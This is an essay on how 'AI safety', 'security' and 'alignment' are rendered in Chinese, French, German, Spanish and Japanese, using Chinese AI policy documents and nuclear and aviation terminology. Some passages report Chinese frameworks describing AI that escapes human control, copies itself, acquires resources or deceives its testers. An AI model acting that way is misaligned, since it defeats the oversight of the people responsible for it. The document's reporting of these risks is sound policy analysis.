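In the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan said that when the Communist Party used to talk about 安全 (*anquan*) and AI, it mostly meant ideological security, political stability and the control of content. From 2021 to mid-2023, the government treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion and left most of it to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) calls these "safety/security evaluations" and explains that they served to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

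The main evidence for a newer meaning is a single clause from July 2024. The Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years at which party leaders set economic and social policy, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the party's official English translation. The clause doesn't specify any risks, so Sheehan interprets it from its context. The clause appears in a passage on public security governance, after items on food and drug safety and on biosafety, while a different section discusses content produced by generative AI. Sheehan concludes that the party was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

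The neighbouring items are probably the best guide to the meaning of such an ambiguous word, but the one immediately before the clause, on strengthening cybersecurity, would suit "AI security" just as well. The party's own commentaries did not settle the matter either. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that a study guide edited by President Xi Jinping and three other senior figures tied AI safety to national security.

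In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed the 人工智能安全承诺 (*rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo*, "AI *anquan* commitments"). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025) compares them with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made at a summit in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to test their own models by attacking them (red-teaming), to disclose what the models can and cannot do, and to make someone inside the company responsible for the work. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese commitments omit the Seoul promise to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one, but they go into more detail on protecting data and infrastructure.

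The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is weaker evidence than either side of the dispute suggests, because it names so few risks. The closest it comes to mentioning a catastrophe is a promise to study "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. It mentions neither weapons nor political content. In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions, issued a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The revision added the misuse of AI in high-risk situations but dropped the reference to uncontrollable elements. The English title changed from "Safety" to "Security and Safety", although the Chinese title still used only 安全.

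TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is much better evidence because it describes the harms its drafters fear. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reprints the main passages in both languages. Under a heading that includes 脱离人类控制 (*tuoli renlei kongzhi*, "breaking away from human control"), the framework does not rule out that AI could suddenly become far more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Elsewhere it warns that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

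*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also highlights the countermeasures, which include circuit breakers for extreme situations and keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that the new material went beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" to humanity's long-term survival.

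An old slogan shows how the meaning could shift without a change in wording. For years party leaders said that AI must be safe or secure, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan thinks they were referring to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Framework 2.0 uses the same three adjectives, 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*), in a sentence about preventing threats to human survival and keeping AI under human control. "Controllable" is a correct translation in both cases, so readers need the rest of the sentence to tell whether the concern is a foreign supplier or the AI itself.

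TC260 went a little further in the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describing AI that has begun to improve itself and asking whether the technology might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at the American company Anthropic.

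### The case for caution

Colville replied to Sheehan and Singer in July 2025, in an article for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Colville accepts that scientists on both sides are right to talk about catastrophic risks, but complains that foreigners pay too much attention to pledges and too little to what a company must do before it can launch a chatbot in China. The important document for those requirements is the national standard for generative AI services, which grew out of TC260's rules of February 2024.

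The standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists thirty-one "main safety risks" in five groups in an appendix. The last column below gives the number of test questions it recommends for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | at least 50 |
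| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | at least 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | at least 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | endangering someone's health, defamation, breaches of privacy | at least 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance in medical information | at least 20 |

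According to CSET, some of the risks named in the February 2024 rules, such as bias and copyright infringement, are widely recognised internationally, while others are specific to the censored Chinese internet. Risks concerning 社会主义核心价值观 (*shehuizhuyi hexin jiazhiguan*, "core socialist values") come first, and the rules call for twice as many filter keywords for each risk in that group as for each kind of discrimination. None of the thirty-one risks is about a model that escapes control or helps somebody make a weapon.

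Colville slightly overstates the requirement in writing that companies must build a 测试题库 (*ceshi tiku*, "test question bank") of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. The figure comes from an appendix marked "for reference" by the drafters, and the T in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. The difference may be small in practice, because the main text sets a pass mark of at least 90% of a model's sampled output being free of all thirty-one risks, and Colville points out that a company cannot legally launch a model until the CAC has checked it against the regulator's standards. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the web page for the translation, describes enforcement of the stricter parts as less certain, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

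Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had contributed to the standard. Colville infers that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security" when they signed. The pledge resembles the Seoul commitments, but the same companies were helping to write rules on political content. The standard's list of drafting organisations confirms the overlap, but the inference is less certain, because a company that has to pass a government test has good reason to help write it, whatever else its researchers worry about. Two scientists who contributed to the standard had also co-written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer, so at least some people in China work on both kinds of risk.

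A comparison that Colville does not make better supports the case for caution. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote a sentence from the February 2024 rules telling companies to be careful with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". They found the passage on core socialist values in the same document. The national standard that followed in April 2025 has no such warning about models in its introduction or its list of risks. Five months later TC260, which also administers the standard, gave the same dangers a prominent place in a voluntary framework.

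The standard may focus on what a chatbot says because it is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, where such tests make sense. A company could still meet every target in it without checking whether its model deceives its testers.

Colville also tested three chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, asking each in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. A set of sample test questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, classes such efforts as undermining national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended no programmes and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with praise for official ones. Zhipu's model also answered a different question by saying that Taiwan had no "democratization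 process".

These answers show that political control reaches the finished product, even in English, but they show little else. Colville reports one question put to all three models and one more put to Zhipu's, with no repeated trials and no Western chatbot for comparison. The standard did not take effect until 1 November 2025, so the answers cannot result from compliance with it, though they may well reflect earlier rules and drafts. They also don't show whether the same companies worry about loss of control, since a developer can both censor a model and test it for deception.

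Colville's last argument is harder to answer because some Western writers on AI safety, such as Benjamin Hilton, consider it a catastrophic risk that AI could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. On that view, some of what the Chinese standard requires in the name of 安全 is itself a danger, and the two sides would still disagree if loss of control were added to the list.

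### What reaches Chinese readers

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), a study for the website AI Frontiers, suggests that Chinese readers have met the English sense of "AI safety", even though their own word for it is broad. Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese articles, posts and discussions of four essays by Western authors, all of whom expect AI to far surpass humans within a few years. The essays included *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between the United States and China, and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Duff estimates that coverage of each of these two had more than a million readers.

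The 61 sources generally preserved the essay's arguments about risk, so their readers could learn why some people expect advanced AI to escape human control. Of these sources, 85% were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. Most of the 61 were technology and finance outlets with no say over policy.

They were less likely to learn what the essays said about China. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% did for Amodei's essay. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Chinese Communist Party with "large state entities". 华尔街见闻 (*Hua'erjie jianwen*, "Wall Street news"), a financial site, translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. Duff thinks individual editors made these cuts rather than the state, because the originals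 are freely available in China and some sources discussed the subject openly.

The missing paragraph and Colville's last argument are about much the same danger, a government using AI to tighten its control over people. That translation gave Chinese readers the Western idea of AI safety without this risk, and a better Chinese word for "safety" would not have restored it.

### The word and the policy

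This dispute is partly about the term 人工智能安全, which can refer to catastrophic risks, political content or both. None of these is its one real meaning. Sheehan said in 2024 that deepfakes fall outside the concept as high-level policy documents use it. That may be true of those documents, but it is not true of official Chinese in general, because the generative AI standard uses 安全 for harmful content throughout.

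The English words are no better as a guide, as four of the documents show.

| Document | English for 安全 | Political content | Weapons | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum clause, July 2024 | safety | in a separate section | not named | not named | party policy |
| Company commitments, December 2024 | safety, or both words | not named | not named | "uncontrollable elements" | voluntary |
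| Generative AI standard, April 2025 | security (drafters), safety (CSET) | first on the list | absent from the list | absent from the list | recommended, but supports official approval |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | safety | yes | yes | yes | guidance |

The other part of the disagreement is about policy, and it is smaller than it sounds. Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. They differ mainly in expecting more from non-binding documents. They think China turns guidance into standards quickly, and note that TC260 drafted a plan for new standards four months after the first framework. However, the standards from that plan that they report as already in force are about labelling AI-generated content, which is part of the older concern with controlling content.

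Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, discussed version 3.0 in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) and said that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a 尺子 (*chizi*, "ruler") to measure companies. Even if they do, a test for loss of control in the standard that companies use to get a chatbot approved would be stronger evidence for Sheehan and Singer. Anyone can check the standard's list of thirty-one risks for such a test, whether its English title says "safety" or "security".

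## Safety and security in French, German, Spanish and Japanese

Languages other than Chinese also use one word for both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commented on the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It wrote that English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, but its only example of a language that doesn't was Chinese.

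Nuclear engineering offers better evidence, because its translators have struggled with "safety" and "security" for decades. Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues (2020) report in *Lost in Translation*, a conference poster on nuclear security vocabulary, that four of the six official languages of the United Nations use the same word for both. That count may be one too high, because Arabic has أمان (*aman*) for nuclear safety and أمن (*amn*) for nuclear security. Chinese, Spanish and Russian each have one everyday word for both, so the Center's claim holds for some major languages. But Spanish and Russian speakers can make the distinction by adding a word, and in some technical fields they have agreed which word to add. French has two words, but their meanings swap between fields, which may be worse for a translator than having only one word. Japanese, which is not an official UN language, makes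 a finer distinction than English.

### The nuclear pairs

Nuclear engineers need separate names for the danger of accidents, such as a reactor overheating, and the danger of deliberate acts, such as the theft of fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards and security guidance for its member states and translates many of them into the UN's official languages. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) also compiled the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) through their P5 Working Group. It has a chapter on nuclear safety and security with headings in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The Spanish terms below come from the IAEA's *Glosario de Seguridad del OIEA* (2018), and the Japanese terms come from lists of abbreviations on Hiroshima for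 Peace, a disarmament website.

| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | How the terms differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 核安全 (*he anquan*) | 核安保 (*he anbao*) | *anquan* against "protection, guarding" |
| French | sûreté nucléaire | sécurité nucléaire | two nouns from the same Latin word |
| Russian | ядерная безопасность (*yadernaya bezopasnost*) | физическая ядерная безопасность (*fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost*) | security adds "physical" |
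| Spanish | seguridad tecnológica | seguridad física | "technological" against "physical" |
| Japanese | 原子力安全 (*genshiryoku anzen*) | 核セキュリティ (*kaku sekyuriti*) | an established word against an English loanword |

The IAEA's Chinese-language nuclear security plan for 2022–2025 uses 核安保 ("nuclear security"), the precedent for Zhao's proposal. The plan also cites a code of conduct on the 安全和安保 (*anquan he anbao*, "safety and security") of radioactive sources.

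Even in the nuclear field, 安保 does not cover every meaning of "security". The five powers' glossary has an entry for "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a state that is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. In Chinese these are 积极安全保证 (*jiji anquan baozheng*, "positive *anquan* guarantees"). The field therefore uses 安保 for protecting a power station from saboteurs but 安全 for protecting a country from nuclear attack. If Chinese engineers adopted 安保 for AI security, they might still have to write 安全 for national security.

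The terms *sûreté* (safety) and *sécurité* (security) also suggest a sharper boundary than their definitions do. The IAEA acknowledges in its *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l'AIEA* (2022) that the distinction is not sharp. Security concerns deliberate acts that could cause harm, while safety concerns the harmful effects of radiation on people and the environment, whatever the cause. If a saboteur releases radiation, the attack is a security matter and the contamination is a safety matter. The previous edition, *Glossaire de sûreté de l'AIEA* (2018), explicitly counts malicious acts among the incidents that safety covers.

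This is closer to the broad definition of AI safety than to the narrow one, which covers only harm without an adversary. A translator who borrows the nuclear terms for a text about AI should check which definition the author uses, because a French or Chinese nuclear engineer would not assume that safety excludes attacks.

The IAEA also gives a practical reason to keep safety and security apart. Safety engineers can often calculate a risk from the observed or modelled frequency of random events, such as a pump failure. Security specialists seldom can, because an attack depends on what someone decides to do. The same is probably true of AI. A developer can estimate how often a model gives a wrong medical answer by testing it on many questions, but has no comparable way to estimate how often a foreign intelligence service will try to steal the model.

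A fixed pair of terms helps most in phrases that need both. The IAEA's safety standards require some security measures, such as controls on who may enter a plant, because they also make the plant safer. The Spanish edition calls these *seguridad física para la seguridad tecnológica* ("physical *seguridad* for technological *seguridad*"), and the French edition uses *sécurité pour la sûreté* ("security for safety"). The Spanish is long but clear to a reader who knows the convention, and much better than "*anquan*-aware *anquan*", which is how a similar phrase reads to Chinese engineers.

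### What "physical" leaves out

The Spanish and Russian terms may mislead a reader who doesn't know the convention. Donnelly and colleagues complain that the word "physical" doesn't suggest protection against deliberate, malicious acts. The usual qualifier for safety in such languages is "radiation". Taken literally, the two terms imply that radiation is not physical, or that security has nothing to do with radiation. An interpreter who hasn't learned the convention may use the same word for both safety and security.

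They also suspect that the wording affects what people do. Officials who think of security as physical protection may concentrate on "guards, gates, and guns" and neglect dishonest employees, workplace culture, and the records that would show whether material is missing. Authorities that have always handled safety may also be given security, without the power to impose requirements on the organisations involved. These effects are plausible, but the poster contains no cases or measurements to support them. Countries whose languages have two separate words can also neglect the risk from dishonest employees.

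The adjective "physical" has become less accurate since translators chose it. The IAEA's first security guidance, in 1975, was about the physical protection of nuclear material. Since 2002 the agency has widened the subject to include cybersecurity and accounting for nuclear material, so "physical" security in Spanish now includes protecting a power station's computers from remote attacks.

*Seguridad* without an adjective can also mislead newcomers. In the IAEA's Spanish safety standards, it means safety unless the text indicates otherwise. The adjectives in the glossary's Spanish title vary by edition. The 2007 title has *seguridad tecnológica*. The 2018 title has only *seguridad*, although the editors had left out nuclear security terms until they could revise them. The 2022 title has *seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física*, which covers both safety and security.

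mitcdh, in *Safety Versus Security*, a blog post, describes how this nearly spoiled a presentation. Somebody had written a talk in English to persuade new managers of nuclear facilities that security mattered, and a translator had put it into Spanish. The managers had backgrounds in engineering and safety, and knew little about security programmes. At the rehearsal, someone noticed that the Spanish text no longer showed which of the two subjects the talk was about. It is only one anecdote, without names or dates, but the mistake is easy to believe. The managers could have listened to the whole talk and concluded that it was about the work they already did.

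To solve the problem before translation begins, Donnelly and colleagues advise English authors to replace "security" where they can with "protection against malicious acts". In Spanish, this becomes *defensa contra actos dolosos* ("defence against malicious acts"). Their Russian version is защищенность против несанкционированных действий (*zashchishchennost protiv nesanktsionirovannykh deystviy*, "protectedness against unauthorised actions"). It is slightly broader than the English, since an employee who walks into a restricted room by mistake does something unauthorised but not malicious.

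The advice also works for AI, but an author writing in English who wants a reliable Spanish translation should name what is being protected as well as the threat. "Protection against malicious acts" doesn't specify what needs protecting. This hardly matters for a nuclear power station, because an attack on the station is the main concern. In AI, the phrase could refer to protecting a model from thieves or protecting the public from people who misuse the model, which are separate policies.

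### French: two words that trade places

French has two nouns for safety and security, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but French speakers hesitate between them. The Office québécois de la langue française, Quebec's public body for the French language, explains in the *sûreté* entry of its online dictionary of terms that both nouns come from the Latin *securitas*, "freedom from care". It finds little difference between *être en sûreté* and *être en sécurité*, which both mean "to be safe". The entry gives "security" as the only English equivalent for *sûreté*, but one of its examples is *soupape de sûreté*, which is "safety valve" in English.

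In the nuclear field, the convention is to use *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, but older publications do not follow it. The IAEA's former Safety Series was called the *collection Sécurité* in French, even though it included a 1989 code for the *sûreté* of nuclear power stations. The agency's Nuclear Security Series, published since 2006, has nearly the same French title, *collection Sécurité nucléaire*.

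The new texts also sometimes follow ordinary French in using *sécurité* for safety. Even the IAEA's current glossary, whose main purpose is consistent terminology, defines sabotage as a deliberate act that could harm *la santé et la sécurité* of staff or the public. That is the normal French for "health and safety", and *la santé et la sûreté* would sound odd.

French aviation reverses the two terms, using *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security. France's civil aviation safety directorate is called the Direction de la sécurité de l'aviation civile (DSAC). Its *Rapport, analyse et transmission d'évènements sûreté* (2025), a guide for companies with security duties at airports and airlines, defines a *sûreté* event as an incident or observation that reveals a weakness in the protection of civil aviation against unlawful interference. The examples include sabotage, bomb alerts and hijackings.

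Other official sources use the terms the same way. After the loss of Air France's flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, used the name *Agence européenne de la sécurité aérienne* for the European aviation safety agency. In Quebec, the Office québécois de la langue française defines *sûreté aérienne* as measures against malicious acts in aviation and translates it as "aviation security".

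The reversal causes problems when French staff use international systems. A company that reports a *sûreté* event to the DSAC enters it in Eccairs 2, the database of aviation incidents used in France. If the company uses its own reporting software, it must make sure the category field contains the code "SEC". The code stands for the English word "security", but to a French speaker it looks like the beginning of *sécurité*, which means safety.

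Some events belong in both categories. The DSAC notes that an EU regulation on flight safety requires companies to report *sûreté* events that affect *sécurité*, such as a passenger's luggage being on board without the passenger. One report can satisfy both sets of rules, but a company with separate reporting tools has to file one for each aspect. The guide recommends that the two teams analyse such events together, which is much like the joint work between safety and security engineers that Zhao wants Chinese writers to be able to name.

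Translating back into English can also cause minor misunderstandings. The English version of a brochure on aviation *sûreté* from the DGAC, France's civil aviation authority, correctly uses "security". But it uses "national security programme" to mean a national programme for aviation security, which an English reader could easily think concerns defence and intelligence.

The phrase *la sûreté de l'IA* could therefore mislead French readers in different ways, depending on their jobs. A reactor engineer would expect a text about accidents and malfunctions, while an airport manager would expect one about attackers.

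### French texts about AI

The international scientific report on AI safety is a good test of French usage because the British government has published two French versions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chaired both reports, and their expert panels included members nominated by thirty governments. The interim version of May 2024 is titled *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. Its translator used *sécurité* for safety in both the title and the text, for instance in the statement that tests of a model provide no quantitative guarantee of *sécurité*, and used *cybersécurité* for cybersecurity. Chinese similarly has one general word, which a compound narrows when necessary.

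The full report, the UK government's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (January 2025), switched to *sûreté* in its title and subtitle, but a line at the top of the first page still has *la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. That line matches the interim report's title word for word, so it is probably a leftover. Unfortunately, a reader who notices both words on one page may look for a distinction between them.

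The new choice does have an advantage when safety and security appear together. In a note on recent progress, for example, Bengio calls for evidence on the implications of new models *en matière de sûreté et de sécurité* ("for safety and security"). If *sécurité* already meant safety, the translator would have needed another word for security. The nuclear convention provides separate words for the two. But *sécurité* keeps its everyday sense in the same report, where people can enjoy the benefits of AI *en toute sécurité* ("safely").

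Other translations put the pair in opposite orders. A machine-translated framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses *Sécurité et Sûreté* for "Safety and Security", while a French library's notice of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses *sûreté et sécurité*. A reader who sees only one version cannot tell whether the translator followed the nuclear convention, followed the aviation one, or kept both words without deciding which one meant safety. The difference hardly matters in a title, but it would in a text that made one team responsible for *sûreté* and another for *sécurité*.

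Public institutions have mostly preferred *sécurité*. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle in French. In January 2025, France announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA, "national institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of artificial intelligence"). Its members include the national cybersecurity agency, so *sécurité* may well cover both safety and security in its name. An English translator has to choose between the two words, and neither is clearly wrong.

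The French version of the EU's AI Act also uses *sécurité* for safety. A "safety component", meaning a part whose failure could endanger people or property, is a *composant de sécurité*, and "cybersecurity" is *cybersécurité*. French companies have to follow the Act, so its wording probably influences usage more than a scientific report does.

| French text | Word for safety | Word for security |
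|---|---|---|
| Interim international report, May 2024 | sécurité | cybersécurité, for computers |
| AI Act, 2024 | sécurité | cybersécurité, for computers |
| Canadian institute, 2024 | sécurité | not in the name |
| Full international report, January 2025 | sûreté in the title, sécurité in the page header | sécurité |

*Sûreté* seems the better word for a text that discusses both safety and security at length, provided that the author defines it once. For a text about complying with the AI Act, *sécurité* is better because readers will compare the text with the law. Either way, the author should not alternate between the two words for style. The IAEA similarly tells its drafters to avoid variety where it could cause confusion.

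### German and Spanish: one word and its qualifiers

German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so anyone translating it into English has to work out which one the author means. In the AI Act, a safety component is a *Sicherheitsbauteil* in German and a *componente de seguridad* in Spanish. Either phrase could also describe a component that keeps intruders out, such as a lock, but the Act defines the term by what happens when the component fails, so a careful reader can tell from the definition that it means safety. For cybersecurity, the Act uses *Cybersicherheit* and *ciberseguridad*, which are as clear as the English.

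The German *Cybersicherheit* and Spanish *ciberseguridad* are good words for the most common kind of AI security, but they don't cover all of it. A German or Spanish reader may not think of them when an employee copies a model onto a drive and sells it, or when somebody bribes a guard at a data centre. Zhao makes the same complaint about the Chinese word for cybersecurity. Neither German nor Spanish has an obvious word for AI security as a whole.

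German writers can often solve the problem with a compound. In aviation, *Flugsicherheit* ("flight *Sicherheit*") is safety and *Luftsicherheit* ("air *Sicherheit*") is security. Germany's aviation security law, the *Luftsicherheitsgesetz*, protects air traffic against hijacking, sabotage and terrorist attacks. The words "flight" and "air" don't indicate which compound has which meaning, so German speakers have to learn the field's convention, as French speakers do.

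German nuclear regulation distinguishes security from safety with a related noun instead of a qualifier. *Sicherheit* is safety, and *Sicherung* ("securing") is protection against sabotage and theft. The pair could suit AI terminology because both words are short and form compounds easily, but *Sicherung* already has other common uses. It is the everyday German word for a fuse, *Datensicherung* is a data backup, and *Flugsicherung* is air traffic control. Many readers would probably take the *Sicherung* of an AI model to mean saving a copy of it.

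The remaining option is to keep the English words, as German engineers often do when they write *Safety* and *Security* in otherwise German texts. This preserves the distinction exactly for readers who know English well. It is less useful in a law or a newspaper, because a reader who doesn't already know the difference will find both words translated as *Sicherheit* in a dictionary.

Spanish nuclear terminology adds qualifiers to *seguridad* to distinguish safety from security, but these would work badly for AI. The IAEA's term for safety is *seguridad tecnológica*, which people unfamiliar with nuclear terminology would probably take to mean computer security if it were applied to an AI system. Its term for security, *seguridad física*, suggests locks and cameras at the data centre, and so leaves out most attacks on a model. Spanish nuclear engineers can use these terms because they share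 a glossary that explains them, which readers of a newspaper article about AI don't have.

A Spanish translator can do better by adding a short explanation the first time *seguridad* appears, such as *frente a fallos y accidentes* ("against failures and accidents") for safety or *frente a ataques* ("against attacks") for security. This takes more space than an adjective, but a newcomer can understand it at once. The translator must also decide which of the two the English author meant, even though some English authors have not decided themselves.

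Donnelly and colleagues saw a similar opportunity in chemical security and biosecurity. Guidance in those fields was less mature in 2020 than in the nuclear field, so its writers could still avoid the old mistakes. AI is in much the same position, although laws and institutes have already begun to settle some of the terms.

### Japanese: three words for two

Japanese is the clearest counterexample to the Center for AI Policy's claim. Its word for safety is 安全 (*anzen*), written with the same characters as the Chinese *anquan*. It has two other terms for what English speakers call "security". Protection against attackers is usually the loanword セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*), and national security is 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*, "guarantee of safety").

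All three terms appear in the Japanese names of nuclear treaties and organisations. In one list of abbreviations on the Hiroshima for Peace website, the Convention on Nuclear Safety is 原子力安全条約 (*genshiryoku anzen jōyaku*), and in another the Nuclear Security Fund is 核セキュリティ基金 (*kaku sekyuriti kikin*). The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, is 国家核安全保障庁 (*kokka kaku anzen hoshō chō*). The fund and the agency both have "Nuclear Security" in their English names, but the Japanese translators chose different words because the fund is concerned with theft and sabotage and the agency with defending a country.

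The word for "nuclear" changes as well. 原子力 (*genshiryoku*, "atomic power") usually goes with safety, while 核 (*kaku*, "nucleus") goes with security and with weapons. When an organisation deals with both subjects, the translator has to pick one word. The Nuclear Safety and Security Group is 原子力安全セキュリティ・グループ (*genshiryoku anzen sekyuriti gurūpu*), which uses 原子力 with セキュリティ.

Japanese translators therefore face the opposite problem from Chinese ones. They can easily show that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, but they have to decide what kind of security the new name refers to. AIセキュリティ (*AI sekyuriti*) suggests protecting computers, and AI安全保障 (*AI anzen hoshō*) suggests defence policy. AIセキュリティ is closer to the English and probably the better choice, since the institute also deals with criminal misuse, but readers might mistake the institute for a cybersecurity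 office.

Japan's AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, also uses a loanword for safety in its name, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (*AI sēfuti insutityūto*), which reproduces the sound of "AI Safety Institute". This is surprising, since Japanese already has 安全 (*anzen*) for safety and セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) for security. The Japanese government's April 2024 guidelines for AI businesses use 安全性 (*anzensei*, "the property of being safe") for the principle of safety and セキュリティ for the principle of security.

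The most likely explanation is that AIセーフティ covers more than 安全性. In its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI systems, the institute describes AIセーフティ as a state in which a system maintains safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The loanword avoids the confusion of using 安全性 for both the whole and one of its parts. It also connects the institute with its counterparts abroad, which had "AI Safety" in their English names at the time.

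A Japanese newcomer can learn very little from the loanword, though, and it may mislead someone who translates it back into English. "AI safety" is the obvious translation of AIセーフティ, but the Japanese term explicitly includes protection against outside attacks, which Zhou and colleagues excluded from AI safety in their survey of Chinese research. A Japanese report on AIセーフティ and an English report on AI safety could therefore cover quite different sets of papers, even though the names sound almost the same.

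## Alignment

To translate "safety" and "security", translators could start from words that engineers and lawyers already used. They had no such word for "alignment", so they had to decide what kind of relation the English term describes. It can mean that two things are physically in line, that they agree, or that one obeys the other. The English word allows all three meanings at once, but most translations lean towards one or two, and readers who know nothing about AI will probably notice only those.

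### First impressions in five languages

The usual Chinese term is 对齐 (*duiqi*, "matched up evenly"), often in the compound 价值对齐 (*jiazhi duiqi*, "value alignment"). TC260's framework of September 2025 lists the compound among the topics that principles for trustworthy AI should cover, between technical safeguards and collaborative governance. Tsinghua CISS reprinted the passage that December. Most Chinese readers know 对齐 from word processors, where the command lines up text along a margin. Office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. A newcomer would therefore think of spatial alignment before agreement.

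Chinese also has a word that suggests obedience, 看齐 (*kanqi*, "look and line up"). It is a command for soldiers to straighten their rank by looking along it, and the Communist Party uses it for officials' duty to follow the central leadership. The party's English translations render this as keeping "in alignment" with the leadership. Chinese has different terms for AI alignment and party discipline, but English translations may use "alignment" for both.

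Japanese writers mostly use the loanword アライメント (*araimento*). *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, a 2024 paper by Okamoto, a member of a Japanese law firm, uses it in its Japanese title, 法律学としてのAIアライメント (*hōritsugaku to shite no AI araimento*). In *The ABCs of AI Alignment* (2025), a Japanese guide for beginners, a rabbit who stands in for the reader complains that アライメント sounds like a difficult word. Car owners may already know it from wheel alignment.

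A native alternative is 整合性 (*seigōsei*, "consistency"). The entry for *alignment problem* in the online dictionary DiQt, last updated in December 2025, translates the term in an example sentence as 価値整合性問題 (*kachi seigōsei mondai*, "value consistency problem"). An educated Japanese reader would immediately understand this to be about agreement. But programmers also use 整合性 for database consistency, and the word doesn't indicate which thing should conform to the other, since two records are consistent whichever one was corrected. The Japanese edition of *Superintelligence* had already used the word to translate "coherent" in *coherent extrapolated volition*. A reader who sees both terms could think alignment means that an AI's values don't contradict each other.

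Familiar words can mislead readers, who don't think to look them up. English had this problem with "friendly AI", the predecessor of "alignment". According to a commenter quoted on Language Log, Yudkowsky gave up the term because its technical meaning was so far from the plain one that it confused people. 整合性 is much closer to the intended meaning than "friendly" was, but the risk is similar.

Japanese writers who use the loanword still have to explain it, and the verbs they choose specify a relationship between AI and people that the loanword leaves open. Okamoto defines alignment with 沿う (*sou*, "to go along with"), and DiQt describes a superintelligent AI whose values 一致する (*itchi suru*, "coincide") with humanity's interests. A machine-translated article from March 2026 uses 従う (*shitagau*, "to follow, obey"). All three are reasonable explanations of the English word, but *sou* suggests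 that the AI accompanies people, *itchi suru* that its values match their interests, and *shitagau* that it is subordinate to them.

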